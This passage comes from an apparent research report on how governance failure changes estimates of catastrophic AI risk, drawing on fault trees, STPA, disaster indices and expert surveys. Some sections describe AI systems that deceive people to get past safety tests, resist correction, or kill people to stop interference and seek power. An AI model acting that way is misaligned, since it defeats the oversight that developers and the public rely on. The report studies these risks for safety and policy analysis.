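These numbers are invented, and the difference could be small in a company where budgets barely affect the quality of testing. The mistake is fairly common in practice. Paté-Cornell and Dillon found in 2001 that the software NASA was developing for shuttle risk analysis treated accident sequences as independent and did not handle common causes properly. Two NASA centres were building separate parts of the model with it, an arrangement poorly suited to finding failures that cross between the parts.

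### STAMP and STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control in her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In this model, an accident happens when the controls no longer keep a system within safe limits, which can occur even when every component works.

A controller here is a person or thing that gives instructions to a process and receives feedback about it. A regulator controls a company, the company's managers control its engineers, and the engineers control the AI system. Each controller acts on what Leveson calls a process model, which is its belief about the process it controls. Control fails if the instructions are inadequate, if nobody carries them out, if feedback is missing or late, or if the process model is wrong.

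System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, and then draws the control structure, with its instructions and feedback. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether a hazardous state could result if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these unsafe cases.

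Suppose a regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model, and the company must report serious incidents within 15 days, as in California's SB 53. The company upgrades the model, and the new version can help attackers break into power stations, but the regulator still relies on last year's test results. Even if the company obeys the law and the regulator reads every report on time, the order to withdraw the model comes too late, because the regulator gets feedback only after harm has happened. A fault tree with a box marked "regulator fails to act" might include this case, but it wouldn't point the analyst to the missing feedback.

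STPA gives no probabilities, which severely limits its use in estimating how much the total risk would fall with better governance. It can show that the regulator needs to hear about upgrades before release, but not whether that would lower the risk by 1% or by half, or whether the money would do more good if spent on the company's own test team.

Critics of traditional hazard analysis think it gives false reassurance about AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that traditional methods work well when accidents come from broken parts in systems that behave predictably and don't learn. AI systems can violate those conditions, and an analyst using a fault tree cannot assign a probability to a failure that the tree leaves out.

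That point is fair for many fault trees, but less so for SAM, which already covers budgets and incentives. The two approaches also complement each other. On the shuttle, drawing the control structure would have shown that the tank team got no feedback about damaged tiles, but it took a probability model to show which tiles made that gap dangerous. Marais (2005), in an MIT doctoral thesis, has people at every level of an organisation help analyse risk and monitor it throughout a system's life, which at least deals with the problem that any analysis goes out of date.

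### Organisational failure in models of AI catastrophe

AI researchers have borrowed from both traditions. Some models treat organisational failure as a variable, some treat it as a fixed assumption, and some leave it out. Only the first kind lets a user test how changing the quality of an organisation affects the estimated risk.

Barrett and colleagues use STPA to study how people lose control of AI systems. They go through the parts of a control loop (the controller's instructions, its beliefs, the process, the sensors, the delays) and write prompts about how AI could make each one fail. The AI may be the controller or the thing being controlled. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

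The method is meant to cover failures that arise from governance and organisational structure, so the analyst looks for organisational failure as a cause but doesn't assign it a value. The method takes the decision to build the system as given, and the paper says explicitly that the framework isn't meant to decide whether anyone should train or deploy more capable AI. It also covers only a simple loop during normal operation. It leaves out systems with many AI agents and systems with no single controller, and a race between companies has no single controller either.

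In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017), Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum consider an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. They combine a fault tree with an influence diagram, which shows how decisions change the probabilities of events. The events include features of the AI and of the way people research, develop and manage it. The model therefore includes organisational failure as a variable, and an analyst can mark where an intervention would act. But the model still lacks numerical estimates, so it can show that better management would help but not by how much.

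The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which began publishing in 2021, maps a much larger set of arguments about advanced AI. Governance is a variable in one part of the map, where a leading AI project can gain overwhelming power only if governments, laws, norms or other AI systems don't stop it. Another part includes competition, in a scenario where people have AI that does what they want but their rivalry destroys most of what they value.

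MTAIR's section on whether developers could correct a dangerous AI as problems appear leaves out organisational failure, though one would expect to find it there. For an AI that resists correction, the modelled chance of missing the danger depends on how fast progress is and how the AI behaves, including whether it deceives people, but not on whether the company employs anyone to look for the danger. In Paté-Cornell's terms, this part of the model has a system level but no management level. This might be reasonable for an AI so deceptive that no inspection would catch it, but not for one that a careful team would have noticed. MTAIR's developers called the model preliminary and its logic too binary, and they were then still planning how to collect experts' estimates.

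More recent models do contain numbers. SaferAI, a non-profit, published a set of models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. They estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do, using expert judgement to connect these quantities to AI systems' test scores. How well the victims run their security affects the chance of success, but the models don't vary it, so organisational failure is in effect a fixed assumption. The models can estimate how much a more capable AI adds to the danger if defences stay the same, but they can't compare a careful developer with a careless one.

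*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) offers a procedure rather than a finished model. Assessors begin with aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, trace step-by-step paths from there to harm in society, and assign each path a band of likelihood and severity. They must also document their assumptions. An assessor could include organisational failure among those assumptions and vary it, but the procedure starts with the AI, not the company that runs it.

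*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the same kind of pathway, without the numbers, to trace six kinds of catastrophe from hazard to harm. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper also classifies each catastrophe along seven dimensions, including intent and whether the source is human or AI. Quality of governance is not one of them, although many of the suggested remedies, such as checking who a company's customers are, depend on somebody carrying them out.

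The numerical models lack SAM's top link, $P(a\mid m)$, which describes how much more often a safeguard fails in a badly managed AI company than in a well managed one. For ships, the National Academies suggest measuring crews' skill on a scale and using the population of ships that visit the area. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and they differ in so many ways that comparing their failure rates would reveal little about the effect of management.

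Near misses could supply some of the evidence. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, analysing the shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher probability of failure than NASA estimated. AI companies disclosed several serious incidents in 2026. Those reports would be most useful here if they recorded which safeguards failed together and what pressure staff were under.

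## Exposure, vulnerability and response as parts of a risk

The models in the previous section cover failures inside the organisation that runs a dangerous system. Disaster researchers also study the conditions outside it that affect how much harm is done. An earthquake that would be harmless in an empty desert can kill thousands in a city with weak buildings and no working ambulances. On this view, a catastrophe needs a dangerous event, people in its way, a weakness that lets it hurt them, and a response that fails. Governments influence the last three even when the danger is natural, and with AI they also influence the first.

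### From hazard to catastrophe

The usual formula in disaster research is

$$\text{Risk}=\text{Hazard}\times\text{Exposure}\times\text{Vulnerability}.$$

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) analyses the risk of human extinction and the collapse of civilisation in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and the vulnerability. A city in an earthquake zone is exposed, and it is also vulnerable if an earthquake could destabilise its buildings or institutions.

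The same terms apply to an attack in which criminals use AI to break into the computers that control power stations. The criminals and their AI are the hazard. Exposure depends on the share of stations they can reach over the internet, and vulnerability on the share running software with an unfixed flaw. As an invented example, suppose they make 40 serious attempts a year on stations picked at random, can reach 25% of stations, and 20% of stations have the flaw. The formula then gives 40 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2 break-ins a year. An AI company could halve that number by blocking half the attempts, and an electricity regulator could independently halve it by taking half the reachable stations off the internet.

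The multiplication works only if the 20% also holds for the stations that attackers can reach. It probably doesn't, because a badly run power company is likely to both leave its stations online and neglect repairs. If half the reachable stations have the flaw, there are five break-ins a year, even though only 20% of all stations have it.

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into four kinds by how they arose, and match three of these to ideas from law. The examples below are theirs, adapted to the attack on power stations.

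| Kind of vulnerability | Legal counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (it comes with being human) | None | People need food and water every day |
| Passive | Omission | No public programme looks for flaws in control software |
| Active | Negligence | Operators build a centralised, uniform grid, so one flaw works everywhere |
| Intentional | Intention | An intelligence service finds a flaw and keeps it secret for its own use |

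The passive and active kinds match the two halves of the definition of governance failure, an action not taken and an action taken badly. The intentional kind is harder to judge, because the intelligence service may believe that the secret flaw makes its country safer.

The chapter's main claim is that a small shock can bring down a system that is already fragile, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI that causes unemployment and spreads propaganda. Neither would be a catastrophe, but both could leave the public so distrustful that governments rush out bad regulation and cooperate less with each other, which would weaken defences against engineered diseases. They also worry about easy technical fixes, because a government that has paid for AI safety research may feel that it has dealt with the problem and put off the institutional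 changes that cost more.

The decomposition has limits, some of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Some hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, would be so large that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter. An AI far more capable than all of humanity might be another such hazard, in which case nearly all the useful work is on the hazard itself. Repairs can also do harm. For example, AI surveillance that catches someone engineering a pandemic could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. Because Liu and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, it can't show how much any repair would reduce the risk.

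### Failed prevention in every scenario

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues define a scenario by three components: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the breakdown around the world, and a human failure to prevent or mitigate the breakdown or its spread.

In the power station attack, the critical system is the electricity supply, which hospitals, water companies and food distributors all need. To cause a global catastrophe, the attack also needs a way to spread beyond one region, such as a computer worm that copies itself from network to network. The third component can involve failures at several levels. An engineer may misjudge the danger, a power company may employ too few security staff, and there may be no effective monitoring or enforcement across borders.

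The paper's eight example scenarios include weaponised AI, asteroid impacts and nuclear war. Governance failure belongs to the third component of all eight, so it isn't listed as a separate scenario.

Avin and colleagues tabulate the critical systems and spread mechanisms for the eight scenarios, but leave out the third component because it would split each scenario into too many others. For example, a pandemic that begins because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases needs different remedies from one that begins when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. The framework is a good checklist of what might fail, but it doesn't include the probability of each failure.

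In their diagnosis of the Fukushima nuclear accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, and people moved between the industry and its regulator. A ministry told both to make its country a leader in AI and to restrain the companies that could achieve this would have much the same conflict of interest.

The classification can also show which measures would help in several scenarios. Ways to produce food without sunlight, for example, would be useful after an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war, and better governance could help in all eight scenarios. But Avin and colleagues warn that a widely relevant measure isn't necessarily a priority, because it may still be expensive or ineffective.

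### Three layers of defence

To compare measures, the parts need probabilities. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a danger has to get through. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive and recover even if it does. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

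$$p=c\times g\times e,$$

where $c$ is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, $g$ the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has begun, and $e$ the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The probability of a global catastrophe is just $c\times g$.

For the attack on power stations, invented values of 10%, 20% and 1% give a 2% chance of global catastrophe and a 0.02% chance of extinction. Halving $c$ or $g$ would halve both chances. Halving $e$, for example with self-sufficient shelters, would halve the chance of extinction and leave the chance of global catastrophe at 2%.

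Cutting a layer's probability of failure by five percentage points reduces the overall risk more when that probability is low. It would halve $c$, from 10% to 5%, but reduce $g$ by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times each probability can be halved for the money. A layer that nearly always fails may be a poor investment. For example, little can be done to stop the damage from a large asteroid from spreading after impact, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and storing food instead. A large budget should usually cover all three layers, because the cheap improvements in each one run out, but a small budget may do more good in a single layer.

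They also apply the layers to a rogue AI. In their scenario, a system learns far faster than anyone foresaw and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Its developers didn't know about the danger, so no one had written a rule against it. The damage could grow from local to global in one step, which would leave little time to respond. Finally, the AI looks for survivors, so a shelter that protects people from a virus may not protect them from the AI.

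The formula leaves out interactions between layers, as the paper acknowledges, and these could be large for AI. In the next example, some rogue AI systems are clumsy and the rest are good at deceiving people.

| | Clumsy AI causes a catastrophe | Deceptive AI causes a catastrophe | $c$ | $g$ | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new safety tests | 8% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| After new safety tests | 3% | 2% | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

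The response fails against 10% of clumsy systems and 60% of deceptive ones. The new tests catch most of the clumsy systems but none of the deceptive ones, so the systems that still get through are harder to stop on average. Although $c$ has halved, the risk has fallen by only a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%. An analyst who kept $g$ at 20% would expect the risk to fall to 1%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat bad global governance as a risk factor that weakens the layers. If failing governance doubled $c$, $g$ and $e$, the chance of global catastrophe would be four times as high and the chance of extinction eight times, because governance would be a common cause of failure in all three layers. Smaller disasters can also weaken the layers. In the deadliest accident in aviation, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so much traffic to theirs that planes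 could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The paper leaves open whether it is better to work on such underlying factors or on specific dangers.

Official bodies have begun to use similar distinctions. The research organisation RAND (2024) assessed six threats, including AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics. It describes the factors causing each risk separately from the risk's likelihood and consequences, which it estimates only "where feasible". Weak governance fits among these factors. In 2023, UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential, meant to build on their earlier joint work on defining hazards.

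### Governance inside a working index

Disaster agencies already calculate risk scores that include governance. A partnership of international organisations produces the INFORM Risk Index, which rates 191 countries from 0 to 10 on their risk of humanitarian crises. According to INFORM, the crisis bureau of the UN Development Programme has coordinated the partnership since January 2026, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre leads the scientific work.

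INFORM's *Methodology* divides vulnerability in two. One part, still called vulnerability, covers the circumstances of households and individuals. The other, lack of coping capacity, covers institutions and infrastructure. The formula is

$$\text{Risk}=(\text{Hazard and exposure})^{1/3}\times(\text{Vulnerability})^{1/3}\times(\text{Lack of coping capacity})^{1/3}.$$

The Philippines scores 5.3 in the 2026 edition and ranks 46th, as reported in BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026). If its lack of coping capacity fell by 20% and nothing else changed, the new score would be

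$$5.3\times 0.8^{1/3}\approx 4.9.$$

Halving the Philippines' lack of coping capacity would lower the score to 4.2. To halve the score through coping capacity alone, the country would have to remove seven-eighths of the shortfall. A 20% improvement in institutions, without better infrastructure, would lower the score only to about 5.1, because institutions are one of two categories in the coping-capacity dimension.

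These answers depend on the cube root, which the designers chose. A 20% cut in one factor lowers the risk by 20% in the layers model, but lowers the INFORM score by 7%. Neither figure comes from observing what happened after a government improved. The INFORM score also isn't a probability, so a score of 5 doesn't mean a country is half as likely to have a crisis as one scoring 10.

The institutional part of the score has two equally weighted components. One is a government's own report on how well it carried out the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan for reducing disaster risk. The other averages the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. The Joint Research Centre uses these outside measures to offset any inflation in governments' own grades. The outside measures rely heavily on perceptions, so a country's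 reputation can affect its score.

*JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) concludes that the index represents most of its data adequately and that its risk categories hold up under other reasonable methods. It also finds that much of the Hyogo data is at least ten years old, so a government that has since closed its disaster agency could still score well on that measure. The indicators of natural hazards correlate weakly, and sometimes negligibly, with the final score, while those for vulnerability and coping capacity correlate well with it. The differences between countries' scores therefore probably reflect poverty and institutions more than earthquakes and storms.

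The formula also ignores how one dimension affects another. If a government moves people off a flood plain, it reduces their exposure as well as improving its measured coping capacity. The calculation for the Philippines would leave out the reduction in exposure and could therefore understate the effect of better governance.

INFORM's *Results and data* reports that global risk rose between 2016 and 2025. More people were exposed to natural hazards and conflict, and people became more vulnerable, particularly after 2020. Institutions and coping capacity improved, but not enough to offset these increases. Whether this shortfall was a governance failure depends on whether governments neglected feasible options.

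A country index is also limited as a measure of AI risk, because a developer in one country can release a model that endangers all the others. The Global Governance Forum's *Putting Risk on the Agenda* presents a catastrophic risk index whose first pillar is quality of governance. It places Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Switzerland and Iceland among the countries least at risk, and Yemen and Afghanistan among those most at risk. The ranking may well show which countries would cope best with a disaster, but Norway's protection from AI also depends on regulators in the United States and China.

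### The COVID-19 test

The Global Health Security Index is one of the few governance indices that a global catastrophe has tested. Published in October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, it scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics and pandemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. By the end of 2020, both had reported far more COVID-19 deaths per person than most countries.

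Aitken and colleagues found in *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (2020) that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19 "in the opposite direction". Countries with higher scores reported more cases and deaths.

That comparison was biased against the index. COVID-19 was much more dangerous for old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. They also tend to record a larger share of deaths. If two countries lose the same share of their people, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%, the first appears to have done three times as badly.

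Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*. They used estimates of excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) instead of reported deaths, and adjusted for each country's age structure and income. With these changes, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. However, the result did not hold when they replaced their main mortality estimates with those from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers had also worked on the index, so an independent replication would be useful.

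Another study, published in *The Lancet* in 2022 by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, covered 177 countries and also tried to correct for age and under-reporting. It found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more strongly associated with fewer infections.

The early result was therefore probably an artefact, but it is still unclear whether the index predicted anything useful. If it did not, one plausible reason is that it measured what countries were able to do rather than what they did. A country with excellent laboratories and emergency plans would get a high score even if its leaders ignored them, which would be a clear governance failure because they could have used them.

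### Grading AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades leading AI developers on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and accountability. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people.

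Such grades are useful for comparing what companies have promised and published, but they can't yet show how much safer a company with a C+ is than one with a D. No AI catastrophe has tested the grades, and a company could earn a good grade for a safety framework and then ignore the framework under pressure from a rival, much as a well-prepared country could ignore its pandemic plan. Companies could also game the grades, as with any risk score.

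Incident reports from AI companies could provide a partial test, but the COVID-19 studies show how easily such a test could mislead. A company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. If one developer detects 90% of its incidents and reports 18, and another detects 20% and reports 6, the first appears to have had three times as many incidents, when it actually had 20 and the second had 30. Developers with the most capable models and the most customers also have more opportunities for incidents, just as countries with older populations had more people at high risk of dying from COVID-19.

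Even with well over a hundred countries to compare, researchers who adjusted for such differences still disagreed. There are fewer than a dozen leading AI developers, which is too few to adjust their overall grades in the same way. It would be more practical to test individual safeguards inside each company, such as by checking whether a promised evaluation took place before every release, what it missed, and whether anyone delayed a release because of it.

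## What experts estimate with and without better governance

There are too few leading AI companies to measure the effect of better governance by comparing them, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. They usually ask each expert for two probabilities of catastrophe, one if governments and companies carry on as they are and one if they do more. The difference is the expert's estimate of how much the extra effort would reduce the risk. Its usefulness depends mostly on how precisely the question describes the catastrophe and the effort.

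### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts this question about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk to qualify. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked for a company that develops the most advanced AI.

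The 24 risks were the categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For the five years to 2030, they divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of catastrophe.

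The panel estimated the probability of catastrophe under two scenarios. Under business as usual, nobody adds AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table gives the panel's average estimates, except in the last column, which is calculated from them.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
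|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 58% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, an AI with the wrong goals or an accident. The two overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either.

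Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

Risks that started high generally fell most. Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations. Those risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had more room to fall. The third doesn't fully explain the result for competitive dynamics, which started lower than power centralisation and ended well below it. The panel may have thought that governments can reduce competitive pressure more easily than they can redistribute power. One expert suggested that AI companies could set up a mutual insurer and police each other through it, with small nudges from government. Another pointed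 out that mitigations aimed at safety don't address market power, and that competition law moves slowly. But the intervals are wide, so the ranking of the risks is much less certain than the precise estimates make it look.

### What counted as catastrophic

The panel's "catastrophic" level began at a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or harms that can't be measured in money, such as a global collapse of democracy. One expert noted that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would meet the financial threshold if they lost a year's work, even in a future that was good for most people. Hardly anyone would call that a global catastrophe.

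In their comments, several experts also added up losses over time, treating the financial threshold as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. One of them judged that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Others may have pictured a single attack on the scale of a war, and the average combines both kinds of estimate.

This helps explain why the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities is about sixty times the 0.35% that AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was far higher, so the two results don't contradict each other.

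Because the definition is broad, the estimated effect of mitigations also may not apply to the worst cases. Suppose that the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks consists of a 20% chance of huge financial losses and a separate 1% chance of mass death. If ordinary security measures cut the first to 11% and do nothing about the second, the total falls to 12%, as the panel estimated, but the risk of mass death hasn't changed. This split is invented, and the published averages are equally compatible with the reverse, in which mitigations mainly reduce the risk of mass death.

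### What the experts had to imagine

Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence. They worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety, would influence the answers without meaning much even to specialists. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

The experts' written comments proposed different kinds of measures. For dangerous capabilities, one expert listed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release, incident reporting and rules that block deployment after a failed test. For weapons and cyberattacks, another thought the pragmatic mitigation was for all sides to have the same AI capabilities, so that they reach a kind of balance. That would spread access to powerful AI, which the first expert's measures would restrict. A third expert, writing about misaligned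 AI, expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress. A fourth objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear regulators don't economise on safety.

"Business as usual" is vague too. It excludes additional safeguards, but an expert could reasonably wonder whether a law passed but not yet in force counts as an additional safeguard.

Averaging such answers can hide sharp disagreement about how much governance would help. When rating dangerous capabilities, for example, one expert might think mitigations would cut the risk from 30% to 12%, while another might think they would cut it only from 13% to 12%. Their answers would average 21.5% without mitigations and 12% with them, the same as the panel's figures. The panel disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale.

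On average, experts rated all 24 risks as less severe in the mitigation scenario, and every change was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who rates the same danger with and without mitigations will rarely rate it as more severe with them. Average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-level scale for every risk, a narrow range for dangers as different as offensive content and biological weapons. The experts may have been applying a general discount for any action at all. One participant noticed a shift of about five percentage points in their own answers and wondered how much of it came from a preference for round numbers.

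MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website for Saeri and colleagues' project, concludes that AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. That fits the race models and the panel's views about who is responsible. However, the researchers did not ask which mitigations work, and no expert estimated how much enforcement would lower the risk.

The choice of experts probably raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each rated only their own subjects. Specialists also often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, as they did in the 2022 tournament. If the panel overestimated the risk in both scenarios by the same factor, the estimated share of risk removed by better governance would still be right, but the factor may differ between scenarios.

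### Governance failure as one of the 24 risks

The list of risks included governance failure, which the Repository defines as oversight that doesn't keep pace with AI. On the panel, 155 experts (57%) claimed to know about it, more than for any other risk except lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues put competitive dynamics and governance failure at 14–17% under business as usual. Competitive dynamics is at the top of that range, so the panel's average for governance failure is about 14%. With mitigations, the average must be between 5% and 10%, because governance failure is not among the five risks that stayed above 10% and no risk fell below 5%.

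The study's supplement contains a much higher figure of 40%, nearly three times the panel's average. It comes from one anonymous expert, whose comment Saeri and colleagues included as an example of the panel's reasoning. The expert calls governance failure a direct cause of other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment, and gives the example of states that secretly develop autonomous weapons which later threaten people far beyond the original battlefield.

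That one disaster would fit under governance failure, competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Under the survey's instructions, an expert rating each risk separately could count it four times. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens. They warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so the separate estimates can't be added up to get that probability.

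The 5–10% left under the mitigation scenario is hard to interpret. The scenario assumes that organisations and governments make efforts to address the risks, which already rules out much governance failure. The remainder might come from rules that arrive too late, weak enforcement or countries that do nothing. It might also come from dangers that no feasible policy would have prevented, which are not governance failures under the definition used here.

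The other rows probably show what governance failure contributes to the danger better than its own row does. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is a rough estimate of how much of that risk depends on people not making pragmatic efforts. This estimate has all the problems described above, but it reflects governance as something that changes the chance of a catastrophe rather than as another catastrophe.

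The panel also rated different groups on their responsibility for dealing with each risk and their vulnerability to it. It rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) as most responsible, usually 4 or 5 out of 5, and users and the public as most vulnerable. One expert rejected the high rating for regulators, comparing it to holding judges responsible for crime, because a regulator's job is to make others fix the problem. More data wouldn't settle that disagreement, because responsibility is partly a moral question.

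Saeri and colleagues point out that the two most responsible groups could weaken together. Competition gives developers a reason both to neglect precautions and to lobby for weaker regulation. In fault-tree terms, competition is a common cause of both problems, so a regulator is less of a backup for a careless company than it appears.

### Named safeguards against an engineered epidemic

A narrower question avoids several of these problems. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, gained particular abilities, and if governments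 and companies adopted particular safeguards.

The median expert initially put the risk at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% assuming LLMs had several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Two kinds of safeguard together lowered the median to about 0.4%. AI companies would keep such models under their own control and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse). Governments would require makers of custom DNA and RNA to screen their orders and customers.

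So the safeguards would remove about 73% of the risk that exists with the more capable models. The increase due to AI appears to shrink by 92%, from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1, but part of that drop comes from screening, which also stops people who never use AI. If screening halved the original 0.3%, for example, the remaining 0.4% would contain 0.15 points of the original risk and 0.25 points from AI, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of AI's contribution.

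An estimate that names specific measures is easier to check than one that refers only to "pragmatic mitigations." A government can find out whether it has a screening law, and an expert who doubts the 0.4% can say which part of the screening would fail. If a government could have passed the law and didn't, that is a specific governance failure with an estimated effect on risk.

The study also holds the LLMs' abilities constant with and without the safeguards. The Delphi panel's experts, by contrast, could count slower AI progress as a mitigation, so their figures combine the effects of having less dangerous AI and of handling dangerous AI better.

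Even so, the answers don't measure what the policies would do. An expert who imagines a world with mandatory screening may also imagine better laboratories and more alert governments, because those tend to go together. Screening DNA orders also guards against only one kind of attack and would not affect the risk of losing control of an AI system, so estimates of its benefit are little help in judging that risk.

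Most participants thought that LLMs would not match the virologists before 2030, but tests suggested that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. The 1.5% estimate therefore seems more relevant to the present, though a model that scores well on a written test may not be able to help someone in a laboratory.

Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of how access to LLMs affects people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs, they would associate it with a doubling of that risk. The smaller increase in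 risk makes sense if skill is only one obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and the wish to kill a great many people.

The Delphi study relied on specialists alone, and this trial is a reason not to, although one trial is a small test of anyone's forecasting. The newer forecasts depend on evidence about what LLMs can do, so they don't update the 0.4% estimate for a world with safeguards.

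Gan's estimate does depend on policy, falling from 75% to 47% under a common limit on capability research. However, it comes from a model with assumed inputs, not from a group of forecasters.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An older approach breaks the catastrophe into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, released in April 2021. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He estimated the probability that each of six premises would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column marks where human choices are involved.

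| Premise | Probability | Does it depend on human choices? |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Mostly technical, though investment matters |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Yes |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Mostly technical |
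| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% | Partly, because somebody has to put them to use |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Partly, because people can respond |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No, this is mainly a judgement of value |

The probabilities of the six premises multiply to about 5%. Those of the second, fourth and fifth premises, which depend most on human choices, multiply to 21%, and those of the other three to 25%. If better governance halved the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises, the overall product would fall to 1.3%.

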